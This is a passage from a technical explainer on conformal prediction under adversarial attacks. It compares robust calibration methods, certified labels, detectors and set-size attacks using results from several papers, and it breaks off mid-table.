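A defender who knows the type of attack but not its strength can use Qian and Xing's formula, described earlier, to estimate how wide a range of strengths keeps coverage acceptable. With a 90% target, they count coverage of 87% to 93% as acceptable when illustrating the theory and 88% to 92% in their experiments. The version of the study presented at ICML 2026 leaves the acceptable coverage range to the user.

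A wider range of acceptable coverage allows a wider range of attack strengths. Suppose the true label's probability changes by up to 2 per unit of distance, and any interval of width 0.01 near the cut-off contains the true-label probabilities of about 0.5% of photographs. By Qian and Xing's formula, coverage would stay between 88% and 92% over a range of attack strengths 0.02 wide, and between 87% and 93% over one 0.03 wide. Qian and Xing recommend the weakest calibration attack that keeps coverage acceptable over the strengths the user expects.

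The test attacks ranged from 2/255 to 14/255 when calibration used 8/255, and from 10/255 to 22/255 when it used 16/255. Adversarial training made the sets substantially smaller. In a preliminary trial on CIFAR-100, RSCP did not maintain coverage at 8/255.

This guarantee is weaker because the theory covers only attackers who make small ℓ2 changes in the direction that most increases the classifier's error.

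### Covering most changes instead of all

Much of the extra size of a robust set comes from guarding against the single worst change. In *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead require coverage under most changes. They assume that the change is drawn at random from a known distribution within the radius, independently of the photograph. The set then contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over photographs and changes.

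Their method calculates two thresholds, one inside the other:

1. For each calibration photograph, draw many random changes and compute the true label's score after each one.
2. Find the score that a share q of the changes stay at or below. This is the photograph's own threshold.
3. Set the final threshold so that a share p of the photographs have their own threshold at or below it.

The user chooses p somewhat above 1 − α and sets q = (1 − α)/p. For a 90% target, p could be 95%, which makes q about 94.7%. At least 95% of photographs then keep their true label in the prediction set under at least 94.7% of the changes, which meets the target because 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.90. If p is exactly 90%, q is 100%, and the method must cover every change.

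A user who cares only about the combined average can add one random change to each calibration photograph and use the ordinary procedure. The two thresholds also control how the misses are spread, so that most photographs are safe under most changes. The proof assumes the true thresholds are known, but the method estimates them from samples, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size.

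Ghosh and colleagues tested the method with 128 random changes to each test image, at radii of 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.25 on ImageNet. Ordinary sets fell short of 90% coverage. RSCP far exceeded it, and with the adaptive score its sets had about 30 labels on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet. The two-threshold method stayed close to 90%, with about 20 fewer labels per set on each of those two datasets. The networks were not trained on noisy images, which puts RSCP at a disadvantage.

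Random changes are a poor model of an attacker, who looks for the rare change that works. If only 5% of the changes remove the true label from a photograph's set, an attacker who can find them still succeeds every time. Ghosh and colleagues extend the guarantee to test changes that follow a slightly different distribution from the calibration changes. In the example above, the two distributions would have to differ by less than about 0.053, so the extended guarantee does not cover an attacker who always picks the worst change.

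They also tested a version of the method against images attacked with PGD, using networks trained on noisy images. Coverage stayed within two percentage points of 90%, and the sets had over 10 fewer labels than RSCP's on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one attack, and the relaxed guarantee does not apply to it. The method is better suited to camera noise, bad weather and similar disturbances than to deliberate attacks. It adds no computation when the system is in use, because all the random changes are made during calibration.

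### An attacker who can ask the classifier questions

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) shows how matched calibration performs when the attacker adapts. An intrusion detection system examines records of network connections and decides whether each is an attack and, if so, what kind. Each record lists features such as the number of packets sent in each direction. Li converted these records to text and trained large language models to assign each one of five labels, such as denial of service. The paper is a single-author preprint, and no other group appears to have repeated the work.

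The attacker in this study can change some features directly, mainly those that describe traffic from the attacker's own machine. Li added random changes to these features and recalculated the totals, averages and rates that depend on them to keep each record consistent. The target was 95% coverage, and each test used 300 calibration records, 300 test records and three random samples. The table shows average coverage for LLaMA3-8B, an open language model, at the smaller of two attack strengths.

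| Dataset | Clean calibration | Clean calibration with weights | Matched calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% |

Calibrating on records with the same kind of random change brought coverage back to about the target, as the theorem implies. Weighting the clean calibration scores, the standard remedy when only the mix of inputs has changed, did not restore coverage. At the larger attack strength on RT-IoT2022, weighting gave coverage of 16%, 73% and 64% in the three samples. The user has to estimate the weights, and a simple classifier could separate clean from altered records so easily that nearly all the weight probably fell on a few calibration records.

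Matched calibration did not always produce useful sets. On HIKARI-2021 most sets had one label, but on CIC-IDS-2018 they averaged 4.2 of the five, because the random changes had damaged the model's ranking of the labels. The true label came first only 32% of the time on CIC-IDS-2018, and only 15% on RT-IoT2022. A higher threshold can admit a label that the model ranks fourth, but only along with the three above it. Coverage for some rare kinds of attack was also below the average, as low as 48%. Using a separate threshold for each label raised the lowest coverage to 98% on HIKARI-2021 and 94% on CIC-IDS-2018.

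Li then replaced the random changes with chosen ones on CIC-IDS-2018, keeping the threshold from matched calibration. One attacker tried 20 changes per record on a substitute classifier and used the one that worked best there. This turned 66% to 72% of the model's correct predictions into wrong ones, yet coverage stayed close to 95%. Another attacker queried the language model itself, trying 20 changes per record and keeping the one that gave the true label its worst score. Coverage fell to about 87% with LLaMA3-8B and to between 76% and 79% with Qwen3-8B.

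The two attackers changed a similar share of predictions, so a defender who monitored only accuracy would have underestimated the one with query access. Twenty random attempts is also a small number. Li did not test an attacker who uses the model's gradients or knows the threshold, and either could do more damage.

### Scoring only what the attacker cannot reach

Li defends against the adaptive attacker by removing the features that an attack can change. If the score depends only on the remaining features, an attack doesn't change any label's score, so the prediction set stays the same and coverage under attack equals coverage on clean records. This holds even if the attacker knows the model, the threshold and the true label. The argument doesn't depend on a perturbation radius, and the defender doesn't have to raise the threshold.

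The idea could help with a wildlife camera that records its location and the time along with each photograph, but it would not help if the photograph were the only input and an attacker could change every pixel. A classifier that used only the location and time would be immune to changes in the pixels, but it would be poor at telling a dog from a fox.

Choosing which features to remove takes care because features depend on one another. An attacker who controls the number of packets sent also controls the packets sent per second. Li looked for such dependencies by making eight random changes to each of a set of records and removing every feature that changed. On RT-IoT2022, five features remained: the duration of the connection and four that describe the traffic coming back from the other machine. Li trained new models on only these five features, then compared those models with models that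 used all the features and with one that left out only the directly controlled ones. Li tested all of them against the attacker who could query the model.

| Features used | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Coverage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 99.4% to 99.6% | 5% to 12% | 94 to 96 points |
| Directly controlled features left out | 94.2% | 93.2% | 0.5 to 1 point |
| Unreachable features only | 85.7% to 92.2% | unchanged | none |

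The figures for all features and for unreachable features cover LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. Li ran 20 rounds of attack on the unreachable-feature version for each model and each of three random samples, or 180 attempts in all. None changed the text the model received. This version was 7 to 14 percentage points less accurate on clean records, and its prediction sets were slightly larger, averaging 1.10 to 1.44 labels.

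The attack could alter only features that Li had already removed, so the 180 unchanged attempts confirm that the removal worked but do not test whether a real attacker could change the five remaining features. These include the duration of the connection and the amount of data the other machine sent back. An attacker could plausibly influence both by keeping a connection open or requesting more data. Li also notes that a search with a limited number of random changes can miss a dependency.

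Leaving out only the features the attacker directly controls may work better in practice. Li tested this version only with LLaMA3-8B, where it lost at most one point of coverage and was more accurate under attack than any of the three models restricted to features the attacker cannot reach. But it has no exact guarantee, and a stronger attack might exploit the remaining features. Li tested both versions on a single dataset by changing tables of features, and nobody has shown that real network traffic could produce all of the altered records.

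### Comparing the methods

The table sets out what each method assumes and what the defender gets in return.

| Method | Attacker assumed | Guarantee | Main cost | Model access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Makes any change within the radius, in a norm the verifier supports | At least 1 − α under the worst change | Slow calculation and larger sets | Weights of a small or medium-sized network |
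| Lipschitz network | Makes any change within an ℓ2 radius | At least 1 − α under the worst change | Special training and larger sets | Control of design and training, without standard attention layers |
| Calibration on known attacks | Uses an attack the defender can run or sample | At least 1 − α against those attacks only | Running every attack on the calibration set, and larger sets | Scores, plus whatever the attacks need |
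| Calibration at a chosen strength | Uses a known type of attack at an uncertain strength | Approximately within a range around 1 − α | Larger sets if the defender overestimates the attack | Gradients, for the attacks tested |
| Coverage under most changes | Makes random changes from a known distribution | At least 1 − α on average over inputs and changes, apart from sampling error | Many scores per calibration example | Scores only |
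| Unreachable features | Changes only features on a stated list and those that depend on them | Same coverage as on clean inputs | Accuracy, by 7 to 14 points in Li's tests | Ability to retrain on fewer features |

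## What does a larger set tell the decision-maker about an attack?

Almost every method in the table above makes prediction sets larger, whether or not there is an attack. A user who gets {cat, dog, fox}, where one or two labels are usual, therefore can't assume an attack. Cresswell gives the standard interpretation that larger sets indicate greater model uncertainty. But in a robust set, some of the extra labels may have nothing to do with the input, and the others may have causes other than an attack.

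### Where the extra labels come from

The table shows three photographs that all get the set {cat, dog, fox}. The numbers are invented.

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Fox | Wolf | A label enters the set if | Why fox enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | its probability is at least 0.08 | The defender raised the threshold |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | its probability could reach 0.18 within the radius | Small changes could raise fox to 0.22 |
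| C | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 | its probability is at least 0.18 | Three labels nearly tie |

For photograph A, the defender raised the threshold from 0.82 to 0.92, as in the smoothing example. At the old threshold, the set would have been {cat, dog}. The defender made the change before the photograph arrived and applied it to every photograph, so the extra label is not evidence about whether this one was attacked. The user can check this by computing both sets, which takes little extra computation because only the threshold differs.

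Photograph B has the same probabilities, but the defender kept the threshold at 0.82 and ran a verifier on the photograph. If the network had been more stable around this image, so that fox could reach only 0.13, the set would have been {cat, dog}. The extra label therefore suggests that small changes to this photograph could move its scores a long way, or that the verifier's limits are loose. A Lipschitz network gives no such evidence because it allows for the same change in every score. Smoothing methods that raise one threshold for all inputs don't give it either.

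Photograph C would get three labels with no robust method at all, because the classifier can hardly choose between them.

Something in the photograph does affect the sets for B and C, but it need not be an attack. Fog, a dirty lens or a dog that looks like a fox can flatten the probabilities, as an attacker can. A photograph of a rabbit, which matches none of the four labels, may also get a set of three or four labels. Instability is just as ambiguous, because some clean photographs lie close to the border between two labels, and so does a photograph altered by an attack that stops as soon as the top label changes.

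### How likely is an attack, given a large set?

How strongly a larger set suggests an attack depends on how common attacks are. In this invented example, sets of three or more labels occur for 5% of clean inputs and 60% of attacked ones. The table gives the number of such sets among 100,000 inputs.

| Share of inputs attacked | Large sets from attacked inputs | Large sets from clean inputs | Chance that a large set means an attack |
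|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 4,995 | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 6,000 | 4,500 | 57% |

A large set is 12 times as common among attacked inputs as among clean ones, so seeing one multiplies the odds of an attack by 12. Odds of 1 to 999 become 12 to 999, which is still a small chance. An attack becomes the more likely explanation only if more than one input in 13 is an attack. A junk mail filter may well receive that many hostile inputs, but a road-sign camera probably doesn't.

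The calculation treats every unattacked input as ordinary and clean. If 2,000 of the 100,000 inputs showed unfamiliar animals, and 70% of those got large sets, they would account for 1,400 large sets. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, a large set would then be about 23 times as likely to come from an unfamiliar animal as from an attack.

The 60% also depends on which attack the attacker chooses. A different attack could produce large sets far less often, and the user could not know which figure to use in the calculation.

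### Changes over many inputs

The average set size over many inputs can be better evidence of an attack than a single large set. Any one photograph can easily be hard to classify by chance, but this variation mostly averages out over a thousand photographs.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sets for clean inputs average 1.4 labels, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and sets for attacked inputs average 2.5. Over 1,000 clean inputs, the average has a standard error of 0.6/√1,000, or about 0.019. If an attacker alters one input in ten, the expected average rises to 1.51, nearly six standard errors above the clean average. Chance alone would very rarely produce a rise this large, but the user still can't tell which inputs the attacker altered.

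Comparing average set sizes also removes the effect of a raised threshold. Unless someone recalibrated the system in between, the threshold was the same before and after the average rose, so it can't have caused the increase.

Rare attacks are hard to detect from the average set size. If one input in 1,000 is attacked, the average rises by only 0.0011 labels, and the user would need about 2.7 million inputs for that increase to reach three standard errors. Over that many inputs, changes in the weather, the cameras and the mix of animals would probably shift the average by more. The standard error also assumes that inputs are independent. A thousand frames of one video may carry only as much information as a few independent photographs, so one foggy scene could seem to raise the average by six standard errors.

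A rise in the average is evidence that the inputs have changed, and the user still has to find out why. A steady average is weaker evidence that nothing has changed. As noted earlier, an attack can cut coverage sharply while ordinary sets keep about the same average size. Some sets may grow while others become empty, so it is better to track the share of each set size than the average alone. (A later section covers formal tests for monitoring a system over time.)

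### Attacks that make the classifier look certain

A small set does not rule out an attack either, because attackers can target the uncertainty a model reports as well as its answer.

Ledda and colleagues, in a 2023 paper, describe an early detector that ran a network many times on each CIFAR-10 image, with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how much the outputs varied. The outputs tended to vary more for attacked images, and the detector caught 96% of these with false alarms on 1% of clean images. A later attack reduced the variation and got past the detector 98% of the time, although it needed unusually large changes to the image.

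*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who only wants the model to look certain, whether or not its prediction is right. The paper's simplest effective attack pushes the model towards whichever label it already favours, so the attacker doesn't need to know the true label.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, the attack sharply reduced the reported uncertainty without lowering accuracy, since it left the top label alone. Ensembles of five separately trained networks, which many researchers consider a reliable source of uncertainty estimates, were the easiest to fool. Another test mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 CIFAR-100 images, for which a CIFAR-10 model has no right label. Without an attack, rejecting the most uncertain images removed mainly the unfamiliar CIFAR-100 ones. After a strong enough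 attack on the CIFAR-100 images, the same rule rejected CIFAR-10 images first.

Ledda and colleagues did not test prediction sets, but an example shows how an attack could affect one. Suppose a classifier assigns a photograph of a wolf probabilities of 0.45 for dog and 0.40 for wolf. At a threshold of 0.82, the prediction set is {dog, wolf}. An attacker who strengthens the model's existing preference might raise dog to 0.90, which reduces the set to {dog}. The top label is wrong both before and after the attack, but the set no longer includes wolf, which would have warned the user that dog might be wrong.

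Ordinary attacks can have the same effect. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) attacked 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and compared the networks' confidence (the probability of the top label) on clean and attacked images. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen clean image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen attacked image. A value of 0.5 would mean that confidence does not help tell them apart.

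| Other kind of image | Chance that the clean image has higher confidence |
|---|---|
| House numbers (unfamiliar) | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-100 (unfamiliar) | 0.853 |
| Attacked, ℓ∞ radius 2/255 | 0.370 |
| Attacked, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 0.105 |
| Attacked, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 0.023 |

The networks became less confident on unfamiliar images but more confident under attack. At the largest radius, they were more confident about the attacked image in nearly 98% of pairs. A very confident prediction forces a small set. With the simple score and a threshold of 0.82, a label enters the set only if its probability is at least 0.18. When the top label's probability is above 0.82, all the other labels together have less than 0.18, so the set has exactly one label.

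Against such an attacker, a large set can be evidence that the input is clean. Suppose one input in ten is an attack, and attacked inputs get large sets 1% of the time, compared with 5% for clean ones. A large set then lowers the chance of an attack from 10% to about 2%.

Defences against these attacks are less developed than defences against wrong answers. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), the same group's follow-up to the 2023 study, describes attacks by Obadinma and colleagues that damage a model's calibration. It found only one earlier work that had proposed defences, which were adversarial training on the worst-calibrated examples and a correction that spreads low scores over a higher range.

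A robust prediction set instead limits what the attacker can gain. In the wolf example, the ordinary set contained wolf when the photograph was clean, so the robust set still contains wolf after any attack within the radius and cannot be {dog}. With RCP1, which uses one noisy copy, this holds only on average over the noise. With robust sets, as explained earlier, wrong singletons make up at most a share α of all cases.

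Even so, a robust singleton does not prove that a photograph is unaltered. An attacker may have changed it without removing the true label, or the true label may have been missing from the start. None of the four labels is right for a photograph of a rabbit, so the coverage guarantee does not apply to it, and an attacker could still turn its set into the singleton {cat}.

### What an empty set shows

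Flat probabilities produce an empty set instead of a large one if the threshold is low, as with the blurred photograph in the first section. An accurate classifier often has a low threshold, so uncertainty about an input can produce an empty set.

Unlike a large set, an empty set is always a miss. The user can therefore check for lost coverage by counting empty sets, without labels or a guess about how common attacks are. Coverage can't be higher than the share of sets that contain at least one label. If the target is 90% and 300 of the last 1,000 sets are empty, coverage on those inputs is at most 70%. With 1,000 calibration examples, an unlucky calibration set would almost never cause such a large shortfall, so the new inputs must differ from the calibration data, through an attack or for some other reason.

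Large sets never contradict the guarantee in this way, however common they become.

Raising the threshold can remove the warning an empty set gives. With four labels and the simple score, no set is empty once the threshold reaches 0.75. An attack that would have emptied the set at a lower threshold now leaves at least one label in it, so the user can no longer count these failures.

*Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2018) uses a different score, which makes the empty set more informative. It is based on how typical an input is of each label, instead of on the label's probability given the input. Probabilities over four labels have to add up to 1, so at least one label gets 0.25 or more even when the input is a rabbit and none of the labels fit. Typicality can be low for every label at once. A photograph of an animal halfway between a dog and a wolf is fairly typical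 of both, so it gets {dog, wolf}, and the larger set suggests that the input is ambiguous. A rabbit is typical of none of the four labels, so it gets the empty set, which suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

Hechtlinger and colleagues argued that an attacked image would probably get either an empty set or one that still contained the true label, but the coverage guarantee does not ensure this. In practice, the system has to measure typicality using features that a neural network extracts from the image, and an attacker can change those too. Ledda and colleagues tested a related measure, the distance between an image's features and the centre of the nearest class. To fool this measure, an attacker only has to move the features towards a centre, and small changes to unfamiliar images quickly made it unreliable.

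### Would a separate detector do better?

If set size is poor evidence of an attack, the user could add a detector that flags altered inputs, but the base rate matters just as much for a detector. The early detector described above caught 96% of attacks and falsely flagged 1% of unaltered inputs. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, only about 9% of the detector's alarms would be correct, even if the attacker did not try to evade it.

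Detection also faces a theoretical obstacle. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a good detector could be turned into a good classifier. A detector here is a classifier that may refuse to answer. It is robust for a photograph at radius r if it labels the clean photograph correctly and, for every altered version within r, either gives the right label or refuses.

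From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never refuses and is robust at r/2:

1. Run the detector on the photograph. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search all images within r/2 of the photograph for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

If the attacker moved the photograph by at most r/2, the search must succeed, because the clean original is within r/2 and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is within r/2 of the attacked photograph and so within r of the original. At that distance, the detector gives either the right label or none, and since it accepted this image, the label is right.

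Conversely, a classifier that is robust at r/2 can be turned into a detector that refuses a photograph whenever some image within r/2 of it gets a different label. If the detector accepts an attacked photograph, the image halfway between that photograph and the original has the same label as the attacked photograph. The halfway image is also within r/2 of the original, so the classifier labels both correctly.

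Searching every image within a radius is impractical for a neural network, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier. Tramèr instead uses it to check claims about detectors. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9. If that were true, there would be a slow classifier with the same robust accuracy at half the radius, 1.45, but the best known classifier at the time reached only 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. Most of their developers had tested them only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of them with attacks designed for the specific detector.

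The argument does not prove those claims false. Extra computing at the time of use might make classifiers more robust, though Tramèr knew of no way to achieve this. Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theory closely. The best guaranteed classifier for CIFAR-10 had 39% accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a guaranteed detector had 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255. The proof does not cover stickers and other patches, because the usual measure of a patch, the number of adjoining pixels it changes, is not the kind of distance the proof needs.

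A system that acts on singletons and refuses all other sets is itself a detector in this sense, so set size can't provide an easy way around the problem. If refusing large sets caught nearly all attacks within r while most clean photographs still got the right singleton, the same rule would yield a classifier with similar accuracy against attacks within r/2.

Detectors can still make attacks harder. Kalita and Singh tested one that applies six mild changes to each image, such as a two-degree rotation or a slight blur, and checks how stable the prediction is. It did well where confidence failed, rating the clean image as more stable than the attacked one in 83% of random pairs at 2/255 and 73% at 8/255.

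They then tested an attacker who knew about the detector and also tried to keep the prediction stable. The table shows the results for four of the networks at a radius of 4/255.

| Attacker's emphasis on stability | Attacks that changed the label | Clean image rated more stable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 81% |
| Moderate | 70% | 67% |
| Strong | 6% | 9% |

The strong emphasis made attacked images look more stable than clean ones, but few of those attacks succeeded. The moderate emphasis is the greater threat because most attacks still succeeded and the detector was much less useful against them. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger attacks of this kind and do not claim that the detector is robust.

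### A certified label or a refusal

Another option is to return one label with a proof that no attack within the radius could have changed it, and to refuse when the proof fails. Randomized smoothing can provide the proof. The system adds noise to many copies of the photograph, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. If a share p of the copies vote for that label, the bound from the smoothing section shows that no change of size r can reduce the share below

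Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

If an attack within the radius can't reduce a label's share of the votes to one half or less, the label still wins everywhere within that radius. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, this requires more than about 69% of the votes. A photograph with 75% of the votes for "cat" is certified as "cat", because an attack could reduce that share only to about 57%. If "cat" has 55%, an attack could reduce its share to about 35%, so the system refuses.

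The certificate still holds if an attacker has already altered the photograph. The clean original is within the certified radius, so the classifier would have given it the same label. But that label could be wrong for the original too, so the certificate doesn't guarantee coverage, which depends on whether the prediction set contains the true label.

It also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to estimate p precisely. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) used 2,000 noisy copies of each photograph, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. They proposed a proxy certificate that replaces the 1,950 certification runs with one. It adds noise to the photograph once and approves the label if the classifier gives it a probability above a cut-off.

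The defender uses conformal risk control to set the cut-off, running the full certificate on a few hundred calibration photographs, which need no labels. If the full certificate approves a clean photograph, no attack within the radius can change the classifier's label for it, so the proxy can't wrongly approve a changed label. Wrong approvals can come only from photographs that the full certificate refuses, so the defender chooses a cut-off at which the proxy rarely approves those.

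The acceptable rate at which the proxy approves photographs that the full certificate refuses depends on the attack radius r, because an attack can make approval more likely. To keep this error rate at or below 5% under attack, with r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the rate on clean photographs must be at most Φ(−1.645 − 0.28), or about 2.7%. With 500 calibration photographs, the proxy may approve at most 12 that the full certificate refuses.

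The table shows results on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5. Each figure is a percentage of all photographs.

| Radius | Full certificate: approved | Approved and correct | Proxy: approved | Approved and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.06 | 56.08 | 56.11 | 48.53 |
| 0.25 | 64.91 | 53.61 | 46.29 | 41.70 |
| 0.50 | 54.65 | 47.62 | 29.01 | 28.04 |

At r = 0.14, about one in five labels with a full certificate was wrong, so stability is weak evidence that a label is correct. The proxy approved fewer photographs but needed only 51 runs instead of 2,000, and 50 of those were for choosing the label. A system can also use the proxy first and run the full certificate only on photographs the proxy doesn't approve. This approved 72.35% of photographs at r = 0.14, with an average of 829 runs.

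The proxy's advantage disappears at larger radii. Zargarbashi and colleagues give no ResNet result for it at r = 0.75, where the full certificate still approved 45.54%. The result is probably missing because the formula requires an error rate below about 0.08% on clean photographs at that radius. That would take around 1,200 calibration photographs, and the study used at most 500.

The proxy's guarantee is marginal, like ordinary coverage. On average, an attack changes the label and the proxy still approves it on at most 5% of inputs. The rate may be higher for a particular photograph or class. It may also be higher among approved labels. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs, up to about 9% of its approvals could be for changed labels. The full certificate has no such exceptions, apart from a small allowance for estimation error. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the proxy where a limited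 error rate is tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

Kalita and Singh's method takes even less computation, but it covers everyday disturbances instead of attacks. It measures the gap between the top label and the runner-up in the network's raw outputs, before they are converted to probabilities. A change to the image can replace the top label only if it moves the outputs far enough to close that gap. The user therefore measures how far the six mild changes move the outputs on unlabelled calibration images, and sets the cut-off for the gap at a high value from those measurements. At a 5% limit, the method approved 23% of images, and in the worst of 84 runs only 0.3% of images were approved and also had their top label changed by one of the six disturbances. The calibration does not cover the more damaging changes that an attacker would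 look for.

### When a set helps more than a refusal

The certificate gives a single label far more often than a robust set does, mainly because the two methods guarantee different things. At r = 0.25 on ImageNet, the certificate gave 65% of photographs a single label, while only 8.2% of RCP1's robust sets had just one label, though these figures come from separate experiments. About one in six of those certified labels was wrong. RCP1's sets had to contain the true label at least 90% of the time, which is hard with 1,000 possible labels and noisy images.

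A refusal leaves the user with no information about what the input might be. This matters little if the next step is the same whatever the input is, as when a phone fails to recognise a face and asks for a passcode. If there are only two possible labels, a set containing both is no better than a refusal, and a set containing nearly all of 1,000 labels is hardly better.

A larger set helps when all its labels call for the same action, as {speed limit, no parking} does in the driving example. It also helps when someone can check the options quickly, as a biologist might with a list of ten possible species. A missing label can matter as much as the ones present. If "stop" is not in a robust set, that is some evidence that the sign is not a stop sign, even if an attacker altered it within the radius.

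How far to rely on a missing label depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In the driving example, slowing down has a loss of 5 and driving past a stop sign has a loss of 100. Suppose a single-label system would refuse 400 signs, and the prediction sets for 150 of them are {speed limit, no parking}. Slowing down at all 400 gives a total loss of 2,000. Driving on at those 150 avoids a loss of 750, but if eight of them are stop signs, driving past those adds a loss of 800. The user gains only if fewer than 5% of the 150 are stop signs. Marginal coverage of 90% does not guarantee that, because the misses could be concentrated in these sets. A user who wants to act on the absence of a label should therefore calibrate for that label separately or choose a smaller α.

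## Can an attacker enlarge the sets on purpose?

The coverage guarantee limits how often the true label is missing, but not how many labels a set contains. An attacker who can't remove the true label can therefore try to add wrong ones. A set with every label always meets the guarantee but gives the user no information. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, for instance, the adaptive score produced sets that averaged 4.0 of the 4 answer options. Peer pressure barely changed their coverage because they already contained almost every option.

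Raising the threshold to restore coverage can make this attack easier because it allows larger sets. The running example's threshold of 0.82 allows at most five labels in a set, while the raised threshold of 0.92 from the smoothing example would allow up to twelve if the classifier had that many.

### The load on reviewers

A hypothetical system handles 10,000 inputs a day and escalates 5% of them, or 500, to human reviewers. Each case takes two minutes, so three reviewers working eight-hour days can handle 720 cases a day.

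If an attacker raises the escalated share to 30%, the reviewers receive 3,000 cases a day, which is 100 hours of work, enough for 12 to 13 reviewers. The three reviewers fall behind by 2,280 cases a day. After one day, a new case at the back of the queue waits more than three working days. If the reviewers try to clear everything instead, they have 29 seconds per case, and that haste may help the attacker if one of the cases is a harmful input they want approved.

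The attacker has to alter many inputs. If 5% of unaltered inputs and 90% of altered ones get escalated, that means altering about 2,940 of the 10,000. This is realistic for a website where anyone can upload pictures, but much less so for a hospital scanner. The user can also limit how many cases from one source enter the queue, though an attacker with many accounts could get around this.

### An attack that aims for large sets

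*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack on set size called OPSA ("optimal size attack"). The attacker wants as many labels as possible to pass the threshold, but usually doesn't know the threshold, so OPSA uses the true label as the reference point. It searches for the change within the radius that puts the most labels above the true label.

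A plain count jumps from one whole number to the next, which gives the attacker no gradient to follow. OPSA replaces it with a smooth count. With the settings in the experiments, each label adds

p / (p + p_true)

where p is the label's probability and p_true is the true label's. A label far above the true label adds nearly 1, and one far below adds nearly 0. The table applies this count to the attacks on the cat photograph from earlier.

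| Result of the attack | Smooth count | Set at a threshold of 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.09 | {cat, dog} |
| One wrong label dominates | 1.60 | {dog} |
| All labels tie | 2.00 | {cat, dog, fox, wolf} |
| Two wrong labels lead | 2.43 | {dog, fox} |
| Three wrong labels tie | 2.75 | {dog, fox, wolf} |

The last result, where every wrong label outranks "cat", scores best under OPSA's objective. At a fixed threshold of 0.82, the attack enlarges the set to three labels but leaves out the true one, so it also breaks coverage. An attacker who only wanted to overload reviewers would do better with the tie, which gives a set containing every label.

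Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration and test images in the same way, which keeps coverage near the 90% target. They did not test OPSA against a fixed threshold from clean data. Their figures therefore show how large the sets must be to maintain coverage against an attack the defender already knows. The table gives the average set size for networks trained with TRADES, a defence described below, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Mini-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, and APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

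| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.51 | 8.81 | 10.91 |
| APGD, 100 steps | 2.64 | 13.54 | 25.70 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 3.97 | 32.04 | 43.19 |
| OPSA, 10 steps | 4.02 | 32.30 | 44.12 |

OPSA roughly tripled or quadrupled the size of the sets, but ordinary PGD enlarged them nearly as much. Across the three datasets and four common kinds of defensive training, OPSA gave the largest sets in 11 of 12 cases, but its lead over the next best attack was never more than about 4%.

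Liu and colleagues found much the same with an attack that maximises entropy, a measure of how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the labels. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, sets averaged 23.82 labels under this attack and 23.79 under PGD. Liu and colleagues also calibrated on attacked images. In that setting, PGD already achieves most of what an attack on set size would, because lowering the probability of the true labels raises the threshold. The experiments don't show how much larger a specialised attack could make the sets if the system were calibrated on clean images.

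### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training aims to make the network itself harder to attack. For each batch of training images, the defender:

1. attacks the images, using the network's current weights;
2. adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the attacked images.

Over many batches, adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to small changes, so an attack lowers the true label's probability by less. A defender who calibrates on attacked images then gets a lower threshold and smaller sets. Under PGD at 8/255, the sets of undefended networks contained nearly all the labels, as described earlier. The sets of Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained networks contained an average of 3.10 of the 10 labels on CIFAR-10 and 23.79 of the 100 on CIFAR-100.

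Researchers have developed many variants of adversarial training to raise accuracy under attack. TRADES penalises the network when its output for an attacked image differs from its output for the clean one. MART gives more weight to images the network gets wrong. Liu and colleagues compared both with ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack. Each table cell gives accuracy under attack, then average set size. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 kinds of bird.

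| Dataset | Ordinary | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
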